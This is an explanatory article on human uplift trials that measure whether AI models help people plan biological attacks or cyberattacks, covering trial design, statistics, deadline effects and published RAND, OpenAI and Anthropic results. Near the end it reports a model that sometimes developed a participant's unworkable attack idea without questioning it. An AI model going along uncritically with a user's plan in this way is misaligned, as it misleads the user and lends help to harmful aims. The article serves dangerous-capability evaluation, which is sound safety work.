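# How time limits and model access shape human uplift trials for biological and cyber misuse

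## What uplift trials measure and what they limit

Uplift is how much access to an AI model improves people's performance on a task. In an uplift trial, researchers give a model to some participants but not others and compare how the two groups do. The method comes from medicine, where randomised controlled trials are the standard way to test whether a drug works. AI developers and government institutes use uplift trials to judge whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

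Researchers run uplift trials with volunteers because nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would follow real attackers, with and without a model, for as long as they kept trying. The volunteers work for hours, days or at most weeks with models the researchers chose, whereas an attacker could take months, send unlimited requests and switch to a better model when one comes out. These differences often make a trial understate what AI adds, but they can also make it overstate the effect, for instance when the people without AI would have caught up shortly after the deadline.

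The meaning of "uplift" varies. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) associates uplift studies with harmful tasks, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, count any gain in human performance as uplift, and OpenAI has used the word for the difference between model versions. The guidelines prefer the neutral term "treatment effect" because "uplift" presupposes a gain. A model that gives confident but wrong advice can make people perform worse, in which case the measured uplift is negative.

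### Why developers and governments run them

Testing the model itself on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions, is much cheaper than running a trial. Models already beat specialists on many biology benchmarks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. It was still unclear whether a beginner could use the model's knowledge to carry out laboratory work.

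In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt biology benchmarks. The benchmarks test factual knowledge and short tasks in a tidy digital setting, but not the manual skill that a protocol requires. They also don't test whether users know what to ask or which answers to distrust. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on a pilot at Los Alamos, also describes skill as a more frequent barrier than knowledge.

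Developers have a further reason to want these trials, because their own safety policies depend on the results. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's commitment to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and Anthropic's to track whether its models "significantly help" people deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. "Counterfactual" here means relative to what the same person could have done without the model, so measuring it requires a comparison group. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, is co-funding a large laboratory trial for this purpose with the non-profit Sentinel Bio, according to its *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*.

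Governments want to know which attackers benefit from AI models. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a trial on hacking tasks. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) explain in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* that little was known about how the risk is distributed across attackers below expert level. Tests in which professional hackers probe a model cannot show this.

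### How a trial runs

Researchers cannot recruit real terrorists or criminals, so they use stand-ins: students, professionals or domain experts whose skills resemble those of the attacker they want to study. For many trials they look for novices, people with little or no training in the field, though the cut-off varies by trial.

Researchers then randomly assign who gets the model. This matters because people who choose to use AI differ from people who do not. They may be keener or better with computers, which could explain any gap in results. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, so the remaining gap is an estimate of what access to the model did.

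Uplift trials compare an AI arm, which has the model, with a control arm, which usually has the ordinary internet, since an attacker without AI would still have search engines and videos. This baseline is getting harder to provide. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, observe that search engines now mix AI answers into their results, so researchers may have to block some sites. Participants in the control arm can also cheat easily by opening a chatbot. To prevent this, Hong and colleagues lent participants laptops for use during study hours only and blocked AI models for the control arm on both the device and the network. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition, in which the model does the task alone, to show whether the human contributed anything beyond passing on its output.

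Both arms get the same task, a safe stand-in for the dangerous one. In a desk trial, participants write plans, answer questions or work on a computer. In a wet-lab trial, they do physical laboratory work with a harmless organism in place of a dangerous one. Graders then score each result without knowing which arm it came from, so that their expectations cannot bias the scores. Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, and the confidence or disappointment this produces may account for some of any measured effect. The researchers then compare the arms, normally counting everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to, even those who dropped out or hardly used the model.

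### Three measures of uplift

Suppose 100 people attempt a task without AI and 10 succeed, while 100 others attempt it with AI and 20 succeed. There are three common ways to express this result, all of which use the medical word "risk" to mean the chance of success.

The risk difference is the success rate in the AI arm minus the rate in the control arm, or 20% − 10% = 10 percentage points. The risk ratio is the AI arm's rate divided by the control arm's, or 20% / 10% = 2. The odds ratio is the odds of success in the AI arm divided by the odds in the control arm, where odds are successes divided by failures. The odds are 20/80 = 0.25 in the AI arm and 10/90 ≈ 0.11 in the control arm, so the odds ratio is 2.25.

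The choice of measure can change the impression a good deal. In every row below, AI doubles the success rate.

| Successes without AI (of 100) | Successes with AI (of 100) | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 point | 2 | 2.02 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 points | 2 | 2.25 |
| 40 | 80 | 40 points | 2 | 6 |

The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio only when success is rare, so reading the odds ratio of 6 in the last row as "six times as likely" is badly wrong. The risk difference measures the increase in the share of attempts that succeed, which is closer to what a defender cares about.

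Vaccaro and colleagues propose the ratio of AI-assisted to unassisted performance as the main measure, partly because a ratio has no units and can be compared across studies. But a ratio of 2 in the marks for a written plan is a very different finding from a ratio of 2 in the number of people who finish a laboratory procedure. The ratio also has no finite value when nobody in the control arm succeeds, because the denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the model has given people a new capability, but in a small trial the lack of successes in the control arm may be luck. If the true success rate without AI is 10%, a control arm of ten people will have no successes about a third of the time.

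### Intervals, power and the floor effect

A trial tests a small sample of the people who could have taken part, and a different sample would give a different result, so researchers report a range. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated trials. For the hypothetical trial with 10 against 20 successes, the usual formulas give an interval of 0.2 to 19.8 percentage points for the risk difference and 0.99 to 4.05 for the risk ratio. The data are therefore compatible with anything from practically no uplift to a fourfold increase. Researchers call a result statistically significant when the interval excludes "no effect" (a difference of 0 or a ratio of 1). Here the interval for the difference barely excludes no effect, while the interval for the ratio, calculated from the same data, barely includes it, which is a good reason not to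 give the significance threshold much weight.

A 95% credible interval is more natural to interpret than a confidence interval because it contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and some prior assumptions. Bayesian methods calculate it by combining the two. The assumptions affect the interval most when there is little data. Hong and colleagues report both confidence and credible intervals.

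Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If AI raised success from 10% to 20%, a trial with 100 people in each arm would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for 95% power, which in this example takes roughly 330 people per arm, because a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. By contrast, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* argues for a significance threshold ten times stricter for new claims, so that early false positives don't set a bad precedent. Meeting both standards would take about 500 people per arm. The case for high power seems stronger when a null result may help clear a model for release.

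Few trials come near these numbers. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies in biosecurity, cybersecurity and other fields, and the median study they discussed had 110 participants. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including one controlled laboratory trial with eight participants. A small descriptive study of how people and models work together, and where they fail, can still be informative, though it cannot rule out uplift. The Los Alamos account argues that such a study need not follow the same rules on statistical power.

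Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend that researchers stop reporting "no significant difference" as if it meant "no difference". They suggest equivalence tests, in which researchers state beforehand how large an effect would matter and then check whether the data rule out an effect that large.

Hard tasks make these problems worse. They can create a floor effect, where so few people succeed in either arm that the trial cannot detect a real difference. In the first row of the table, 1 person succeeded in one arm and 2 in the other. The risk ratio is again 2, but its confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 22, and 95% power would require about 3,800 people per arm. A short deadline can also cause a floor effect. Researchers can give credit for intermediate steps, which more people reach, but the trial then measures partial progress instead of success.

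### What a trial limits

The most obvious limit is working time. Most trials have a time cap, which is the maximum time a participant may work on a task or in the whole trial. Hong and colleagues allowed 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, a long time for this kind of research. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the effect of AI on learning a skill may look very different over days than over weeks or months, and that testing before a model's release often cannot last that long. An attacker's time might be limited only by patience, money and the risk of discovery.

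Some trials also limit how many requests a participant may send (a query cap) or what the requests may contain, for instance allowing typed text but not photographs of an experiment. Someone outside a trial could ask a model about the same problem hundreds of times, using text, images or live video.

The choice of models also limits what a trial can measure. A developer testing its own model will usually give participants only that one, although people with access to several can check one model's answers against another's. Aguirre and colleagues used five models from three companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Models can also change during a trial, because companies update them without notice. Paskov and colleagues heard of one that began to refuse more requests while a study was under way. By the time a trial is published, an attacker could have moved on to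 newer models. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026.

Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that keep a model from helping with dangerous requests. Hong and colleagues had the safety filters switched off, while participants in the RAND cyber trial used models that could refuse their requests. A trial without safeguards comes closer to measuring the most a model could contribute, while a trial with them comes closer to measuring what an ordinary user gets from the public product. An attacker might use a commercial model with safeguards or a freely downloadable one whose safeguards have been removed.

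Uplift also depends on whether the model only gives advice, as a chatbot does, or works as an agent, which runs commands and takes many steps itself. Vaccaro and colleagues list added tools and extra computing time among the factors most likely to increase harmful uplift. An attacker could leave agents running every night for weeks. This matters more in hacking than in biology, where a person still has to do the lab work.

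The last limit is participants' lack of practice with models. Beginners are poor at elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can through prompting, tools and experience. Paskov and colleagues interviewed a practitioner from an AI company who expected little uplift for someone who had never used such tools, but thought the same person might succeed six months later. Trials try to shorten this learning period with training. Hong and colleagues trained everyone for four hours before the random split, which also kept the training from giving the AI arm a head start in biology. An attacker might have far more practice than this, having used models daily for years.

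Not every difference favours the attacker. Participants may get an equipped laboratory and a clearly stated goal, and they need not fear arrest.

A trial result holds for one combination of these limits, with one kind of participant and one task. Six limits with two settings each make 64 combinations, and a trial tests one or two of them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers state the population, task, form of AI access, comparison group and study period for every finding, and not generalize beyond these without more evidence. But another practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that developers' reports on their models often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

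## How a deadline changes the measured effect

Whether participants have a day or a week matters because the same AI help can have a large effect at one deadline and none at another. A simple model shows why. Suppose that a share c of the people in an arm would succeed if they could work for as long as they liked, and that the rest never would. Suppose also that those who can succeed do so at a constant rate λ, so that their chance of finishing in the next hour is the same however long they have already tried. The share of the arm that has succeeded by time t is then

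c(1 − e^(−λt))

where e is about 2.718. The curve starts at zero, climbs fastest at the beginning and levels off at c. Here c is the ceiling and λ the speed.

AI can help people work faster by saving them hours of searching, or it can raise the limit of what they can achieve by explaining something they would never have worked out alone.

### Doubling the speed or the ceiling

In this example, the control arm has a ceiling of 40% and a speed of 0.01 per hour, so the participants who can succeed need 100 hours on average. The table gives the share of participants who have succeeded when the trial stops, first without AI, then with AI that doubles only the speed or only the ceiling. The numbers are invented, except for 156 hours, which is the length of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial.

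| Trial stops at | Control arm | AI doubles the speed | AI doubles the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 3.1% | 5.9% | 6.2% |
| 69 hours | 19.9% | 29.9% | 39.9% |
| 156 hours | 31.6% | 38.2% | 63.2% |
| 1,000 hours | 40.0% | 40.0% | 80.0% |

An eight-hour trial can hardly distinguish help that makes people faster from help that raises their ceiling, which is their chance of success given unlimited time. Early on, the success rate is roughly c × λ × t, where c is the ceiling, λ is the speed and t is the time spent, so doubling the ceiling has almost the same effect as doubling the speed. At eight hours, the doubled speed gives a success rate of 5.9% and the doubled ceiling gives 6.2%. Researchers would need about 160,000 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Yet for an attacker prepared to work 1,000 hours, doubling the speed makes almost no difference to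 the chance of success, while doubling the ceiling doubles it.

The risk ratio and the risk difference can also move in opposite directions as the deadline gets longer. If AI doubles the speed, the risk ratio equals 1 + e^(−λt), where λ is the control arm's speed and t is the deadline. The ratio falls from 1.92 at eight hours to 1.50 at 69 hours, while the risk difference grows from 2.8 to 10 percentage points. Both then shrink, to 1.21 and 6.6 points at 156 hours, and by 1,000 hours the ratio is practically 1 and the difference practically zero. If AI doubles the ceiling, the risk ratio is 2 at every deadline, but the risk difference grows from 3.1 points at eight hours to 40 points at 1,000. Two trials of the same model could therefore report very different uplift only because they stopped at different times.

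The control arm also gains from more time. Without any AI, its success rate is 13 times as high at 1,000 hours as at eight. If AI only makes people faster, then the extra time, rather than AI, makes a patient attacker much more dangerous than an eight-hour trial suggests.

Speed matters again if something can stop attackers before they finish. Suppose the police catch attackers at a constant rate of 0.01 per working hour. The chance of succeeding before capture is then 20% without AI, 26.7% if AI doubles the attacker's speed, and 40% if it doubles the ceiling.

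AI could even raise the speed and lower the ceiling, for instance if people follow a model's advice quickly but learn too little to recover when it is wrong. With three times the speed and a ceiling of 30%, the AI arm would be at 6.4% after eight hours, compared with 3.1% for the control arm. It would fall behind after about 133 hours and eventually level off at 30%, compared with 40% for the control arm.

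*Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms* (Hoos and Stützle, 2013) shows such a crossing between two computer search methods. The quick method led for the first 120 or so search steps but levelled off at a success rate of about 9%, while the slower one would eventually have succeeded every time. Hoos and Stützle point out that when two curves cross, which method does better depends entirely on the cutoff. They also found that restarting the quick method every 57 steps made it about 24% faster than the other. A ceiling in a person's results may therefore come from the approach they took rather than from their ability, and someone who is free to start again could get past it.

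### When the deadline comes before anyone could finish

Many tasks have a minimum working time. Cells take days to grow, and a beginner has to read before trying anything. Psychologists who study how accuracy improves with time add this delay to the same equation. *The structure-sensitivity of memory access*, a study of sentence processing in Mandarin, uses c(1 − e^(−λ(t−δ))) once t exceeds the delay δ, and zero before that.

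If δ is ten hours in both arms, no one in either arm will succeed in an eight-hour trial, even if AI doubles both the speed and the ceiling. This is the most extreme floor effect, and a larger sample would not reveal AI's benefit.

AI may also shorten the delay. If it cut δ from ten hours to six and changed nothing else in the example, 0.8% of the AI arm and nobody in the control arm would have succeeded by eight hours, an infinite risk ratio. By 156 hours, the rates would be 31.1% and 30.7%. The infinite ratio would therefore come from shortening the delay by four hours rather than from a new capability.

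Researchers at Scale AI, a data company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tracked novices' scores over time in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). They asked participants for their best answer at regular intervals, under time caps of 1.5 to 13 hours depending on the task. On most sets of questions, the AI arm's scores rose over time while the control arm's stayed largely flat. The control arm may have already reached a low ceiling, or it may not yet have passed its minimum working time. In the second case, a longer trial would show the control arm starting to catch up.

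On one long virology task, the AI arm's scores fell slightly. The model cannot account for this because it assumes success is permanent, but a participant answering questions can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### Time-to-success curves and censoring

If researchers record when each participant succeeds, they can draw a time-to-success curve for each arm, showing the share who have succeeded by each moment up to the deadline. *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task reveals multiple contributions* recounts the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren's argument for using whole curves instead of single measurements of speed and accuracy. A curve can separate the initial delay, the rise and the ceiling, which may have different causes.

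Some participants have not succeeded when their observation ends. Statisticians call them censored, because they would have needed more time than was observed, if they succeeded at all, and nobody knows how much more. Researchers usually draw the curve with the Kaplan–Meier method, which includes censored participants until their observation ends. Suppose ten people start, one succeeds at hour 5, two leave without succeeding at hour 20, and one of the remaining seven succeeds at hour 30. The estimated share still without success is 9/10 after hour 5 and 9/10 × 6/7, or 77%, after hour 30. The estimated success rate is therefore 23%, compared with 20% if the two who left count as failures.

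The Kaplan–Meier estimate is right only if the people who left would have done as well as those who stayed. If they left because they were stuck, the estimate is too high. The problem is worse if AI changes who leaves, since the bias then differs between the arms.

No such assumption is needed for participants who worked until the deadline, but the curve ends there too. Cancer researchers know this problem well. Some patients never relapse, and when a study ends nobody can tell them from patients who will relapse later. The standard approach is the mixture cure model, which Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, trace to papers from 1949 and 1952. It splits patients into a cured share p, who will never relapse, and the rest, whose chance of remaining free of relapse by time t is S₀(t). The share of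 all patients without a relapse is then

p + (1 − p)S₀(t)

The mixture cure model used in cancer studies, S(t) = p + (1 − p)S₀(t), also gives the share of a trial arm that has not yet succeeded by time t, if p = 1 − c and S₀(t) = e^(−λt). The "cured" patients correspond to participants who would never succeed, and c is the ceiling on the success rate. Cancer studies that stop early tend to overestimate the cured share, so an uplift trial that stops early will underestimate the ceiling.

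At a constant speed, some successes would always come after the trial ends, so no trial is strictly long enough. In *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, Yuen and Musta (2024) propose treating follow-up as sufficient when, among people who will eventually have the event, the chance of having it after the study ends is below a small threshold such as 1%. The control arm in the example would need 461 hours to meet this standard, about three times the length of the eight-week trial. When that trial ends at 156 hours, 21% of the control arm's eventual successes would still be missing, compared with 4% in an AI arm with doubled speed. At eight hours, the control arm would be missing 92%.

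Calculating how long a trial must run requires an estimate of how fast participants work, which has to come from how the curve of cumulative successes bends. In the eight-hour trial, 51% of the control arm's successes would fall in the first four hours, against 52% in an AI arm working twice as fast, a difference too small for any realistic sample to detect. In a 156-hour trial, 69% and 83% would fall in the first 78 hours, so the bend becomes useful for estimating speed.

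A flattened curve is weaker evidence of a ceiling than it seems. Yuen and Musta warn that judging by eye can lead researchers to overestimate the cured share. Silva-Resende and colleagues propose a test that compares the last point of the Kaplan–Meier curve with the plateau of a fitted cure model, but it relies on the model having the right form. When there is doubt, Yuen and Musta would assume that follow-up was too short unless there is strong evidence otherwise, because wrongly concluding that it was long enough does more harm. The same rule seems sensible for uplift trials, especially those with few successes.

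Extrapolating a curve beyond the data can also mislead, as an example from medicine shows. *Health Technology Reassessment* revisits a trial of two melanoma drugs, pembrolizumab and ipilimumab. In the interim results, the second half of the survival curves was heavily censored. Longer follow-up showed a plateau in both arms, which suggests that a small share of patients may have been cured, but the standard curves used for extrapolation did not allow for a plateau.

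### Restricted mean survival time

Researchers often want a single number to compare two curves. The median is the time by which half the arm has succeeded. It is easy to understand but cannot be calculated if fewer than half succeed, as happened on most tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial. The ordinary mean has a similar problem because it depends on how long the censored participants would have taken to succeed.

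Medical trials often use the hazard ratio. In an uplift trial, this would compare the rate at which people who have not yet succeeded do so in each arm. It summarizes the effect well only if it stays roughly constant throughout the trial. When AI doubles the speed in the example, the hazard ratio starts at 2 but falls below 1 after about 83 hours, even though AI has made nobody perform worse. By then, most people in the AI arm who can complete the task have done so, and those left are mainly people who never will.

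Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, describe an alternative. Restricted mean survival time is the average time before the event, counted only up to a chosen limit. On a graph, it is the area under the curve of people who have not yet had the event. In an uplift trial it is the average time participants spend without success, and anyone who has not succeeded by the limit counts as having spent the whole period. For the model above, with limit T, it equals

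(1 − c)T + c(1 − e^(−λT))/λ

With a limit of 156 hours, the restricted mean time to success is 125 hours for the control arm, 113 if AI doubles the speed and 94 if AI doubles the ceiling. Doubling the speed therefore saves an average of about 12 hours per participant, and doubling the ceiling saves about 31. With a limit of 1,000 hours, the savings are 20 and 360 hours. The restricted mean reflects the benefit of speed even when both arms end with the same success rate. By this measure, the AI arm in the eight-week trial was about six days ahead on one task.

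However, a restricted mean cannot make up for a trial that was too short. With an eight-hour limit, doubling the speed saves seven minutes on average and doubling the ceiling saves seven and a half, so the two effects look nearly the same. The result also depends on the limit, so restricted means from trials of different lengths are comparable only if researchers recalculate them with the same limit.

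Both the Kaplan–Meier curve and the restricted mean describe only what happened before the deadline. A cure model can estimate the share of participants who would eventually succeed without a deadline, but in a short trial that estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

### Where the constant-speed model fails

Constant speed is a convenient assumption, and some evidence from hacking supports it. In *Security intrusion process*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) describe an experiment in which undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while researchers continuously recorded their actions. They divide the process into three phases. In the learning phase, breaches are unlikely and owe more to luck than to skill. Breaches are much more likely in the "standard attack" phase, and the times between them seemed to follow the pattern that a constant rate would produce. They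 become less likely again in the "innovative" phase.

A short trial with novices may take place largely in the learning phase, when success is rare and not yet rising quickly. Such a trial will exaggerate AI's lasting effect if AI mainly shortens this phase, and will miss most of the benefit if AI helps mainly with the difficult work afterwards. Trials of cancer immunotherapy have a similar problem. According to *Predicting analysis times in randomized clinical trials with cancer immunotherapy*, trial designers usually assume that a treatment works from the start and by the same ratio throughout, but several of these drugs take time to show a benefit.

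Fatigue also affects how fast people work. Eight hours in one sitting differs from two hours on each of four days, because the breaks let people rest and think about the problem. Converting 156 laboratory hours into an attacker's working hours therefore has to account for how the hours are spread out as well as how many there are.

The ceiling in the model combines people who cannot succeed with people who give up. A paid volunteer may give up much sooner than a determined attacker, or keep attending only for the pay. AI might make people more or less persistent, since Zhang and colleagues found more signs of both confidence and frustration in what participants in the AI arm wrote.

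Because some participants give up, it is also risky to infer the effect of a deadline from how long people choose to work. *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* distinguishes the time a person has from the time they take. Having more time should improve accuracy, but people who take longer may just find the task harder. To measure the effect of a longer deadline, researchers should assign different deadlines at random or record everyone's progress at fixed times.

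Differences between people can create a false ceiling. Hoos and Stützle show that combining easy and hard problems, each with its own constant speed, produces an average curve whose speed is not constant. A mixture of fast and slow participants should do the same. Suppose that the 60% of the control arm who "never" succeed would eventually succeed, at a speed of 0.0005 per hour, or after 2,000 hours on average. This would add only 0.2 percentage points to the arm's success rate at eight hours and 4.5 at 156, which a trial could easily miss. At 1,000 hours it would add 24, for a total of 64% instead of 40%. An apparently higher ceiling in the AI arm might then be the result of its slowest participants working faster than the control arm's.

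Tasks done in sequence distort the early results most. Suppose success requires three steps in sequence, each taking 33 hours on average for the 40% who can do them. The average total is still 100 hours, but finishing early now requires completing all three steps quickly. At eight hours, only 0.08% of the control arm would have succeeded. If AI doubled the speed of every step, the AI arm's rate would be 0.52%, a risk ratio of 6.7. By 156 hours, the rates would be 33.8% and 39.8%, a ratio of 1.18. The eight-hour ratio is large but almost impossible to measure, because a trial with 100 people in each arm would more likely than not record no successes.

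## Biology trials done at a desk

Most published biology trials are done at a desk, which costs much less than laboratory work and does not require anyone to handle a living organism. Participants are usually graded on a written plan or answer, so one arm can score far above the other even if no one in either arm produced a workable plan.

### The first two trials: RAND and OpenAI

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of RAND gave participants much more time than OpenAI or Anthropic have since. They asked 12 teams of three to plan a biological attack on paper over seven weeks, with each member working up to 80 hours. They suggested that each team have a strategist, someone who knew biology and someone who knew language models. The attackers in the four scenarios ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each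 scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot from the summer of 2023.

Four biology experts scored the plans for biological feasibility and four security experts scored them for operational feasibility, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues then took the square root of the product of the two scores, which penalizes a plan that is good in one respect and very poor in the other. One team with a chatbot scored 4.5 for its operation but 1.25 for its biology, which gave it 2.37 overall.

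The teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and the teams without one 3.52. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 64% of the time. The 12 published scores give a 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI of about −1.25 to +0.8 points. The upper end would be a fairly large gain, given that the four internet-only teams ranged from 2.99 to 4.32. The interval is wide because each team counts as one observation however long it worked, so up to 2,880 hours of work produced 12 data points.

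Giving teams seven weeks may also have hidden any time the chatbots saved. One team reported that its chatbot "just saves time" and offered nothing that was not in the literature. Help that only makes people faster would hardly show in a plan that experts first saw after weeks of work, though scores for drafts from the first week might have revealed it. Other teams thought the chatbot had slowed them down, because it refused questions or because they had to check its answers.

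Three extra teams show how much the choice of people matters. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or chatbots. With a chatbot, they scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest of all 15 plans. The third team had a lot of chatbot experience and got the highest score, 5.24. However, the experts didn't discuss its plan as a group, a step that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put the team behind the best of the original 12, which scored 5.11. After studying the chat logs and talking to the team, Mouton and colleagues attributed its biology score mainly to diligent reading of scientific papers, which a patient attacker could also do without AI.

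OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with many more people and much less time. Fifty biologists with PhDs and 50 people with at least one university biology course worked alone on five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. For security reasons, participants worked under supervision in sessions of at most five hours.

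Specialists marked each answer for accuracy on a scale of 1 to 10. Anyone who missed a preliminary step got no marks for the more advanced steps in that part of the task. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. It raised completeness, or how much of the necessary detail an answer contained, by 0.82 and 0.41 points respectively. Some of the gain in completeness may be only because chatbots write at length, while people who search the internet do not write down everything they find.

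None of these differences was statistically significant. OpenAI had set a stricter significance threshold to limit false alarms from its many comparisons, and it notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that. With 25 people in each arm of each group, the trial could detect only very large effects, so the result is weak evidence of a modest benefit and doesn't show that GPT-4 was useless.

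Only two of the 100 participants reached the five-hour limit, and the median participant finished in just over three hours. GPT-4 did not make people noticeably faster. The tasks took 20 to 30 minutes each on average, since they had to be short enough for people to finish five in one session. Allowing more time for the same tasks would have changed little. A longer trial could have set longer tasks, such as working out a whole protocol from scattered papers, and AI might have a quite different effect on those.

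OpenAI suggests several reasons why its results looked more favourable to AI than RAND's. Its biologists used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, the sample was larger, the scoring was different, and people worked alone and for much less time. Because the trials differed in all these ways, comparing them cannot isolate the effect of time.

### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic reports its trials in system cards, which AI developers publish to describe a new model's abilities and risks. For the Claude Opus 4 card (2025), Anthropic hired outside participants in groups of eight to ten and gave them up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed marking scheme.

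The control group averaged 25% of the marks. The group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with the more capable Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic reports these results as 1.70-fold and 2.53-fold uplift. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, which are errors serious enough to make a plan unworkable.

The control group's score limits how high the ratio of marks can go. With the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4, below the fivefold uplift that Anthropic had said would create significant additional risk. If more time raises the control group's score, the maximum ratio falls. At a control score of 50%, it would be 2.

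Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) contrasts its results with RAND's and notes that models had improved substantially since 2023. But Anthropic's participants also had a model without safeguards and at most two days, whereas RAND's teams had seven weeks. People without AI therefore had less time to catch up in Anthropic's trial. Better models probably explain much of the difference in results, but the two trials cannot show how much.

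Anthropic has also repeated a harder trial with several models. Biologists with PhDs write a complete protocol for reconstructing a virus, and graders check it for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The Claude Opus 4.5 card (2025) reports an average score of 0.668 out of 1 for people using that model, compared with 0.498 for people using Opus 4 in an earlier trial.

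Participants had two days in the Opus 4 trial and four in the Opus 4.5 trial, and Anthropic says the extra time is why the control group scored higher in the second trial. It therefore compared each model with the control group from the same trial, and found uplift of 1.82 times for Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Opus 4.5. Dividing the scores by these ratios gives control scores of about 0.27 with two days and 0.34 with four. If Anthropic had used the two-day control score for Opus 4.5, the uplift would have been 2.4 times.

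The ratio rose by only 8% from one trial to the next, but the gap between the arms' scores grew from about 22 to 33 percentage points, so the ratio alone makes the change look small.

These control scores are the closest Anthropic's cards come to measuring how extra days affect the performance of people without AI. The evidence is rough because the two control groups were small and contained different people. Some of the variation may be chance, since the control score in an earlier trial with Claude Sonnet 3.7 works out to about 0.31. Participants given four days also did not necessarily work twice as long as those given two. Anthropic later stated that participants in the Opus 4.5 trial had 16 working hours, which would also fit into two full days. The benefit might have come from the longer breaks between sessions.

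Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview card (2026) reports results for two more models, whose users had 16 working hours over three days. The table shows the average number of critical failures in protocols written with each model's help.

| Model | Days allowed | Critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 4.3 |

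People using Opus 4.6 made more critical failures than people using the older Opus 4.5, who had an extra day. The extra day may have helped, but with ten people in each of these groups, the difference could easily be luck. Either way, the results do not clearly rank the models.

Twelve people used Mythos Preview, and a control group of six used only the internet. Anthropic says the Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than the control group, whose results it shows in a chart. A wiki entry, *Claude Mythos Preview*, gives the control group's average as 11.6 critical failures. No participant produced a complete protocol, and the best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures.

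The success rate was zero in both arms, a floor effect on the measure that matters most to a defender. With no successes among 12 people, the true success rate with Mythos Preview could still be as high as 22%, the upper 95% confidence limit. The average number of critical failures also doesn't translate directly into a chance of success. If each of the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent, an average of 8.4 failures would correspond to a flawless protocol about once in 76,000 attempts, and an average of 4.3 to about once in 136. The average would have to fall to about 0.7 for an even chance of a flawless protocol. Real mistakes probably cluster among weaker participants, which would make flawless protocols more common than this calculation suggests.

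Even a flawless protocol is only a document. Anthropic notes that carrying out such a procedure is difficult even for experts.

Anthropic's card also describes a trial in which ten biologists with PhDs had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario using Mythos Preview. Outside experts judged no plan to be both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes developed a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. All ten participants had the model, so the trial does not measure uplift in the usual sense, by comparison with people who lack it. Graders instead compared the plans with those from earlier models.

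Other developers have published less. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, lists such a trial for Anthropic but none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. It evidently does not count OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4.

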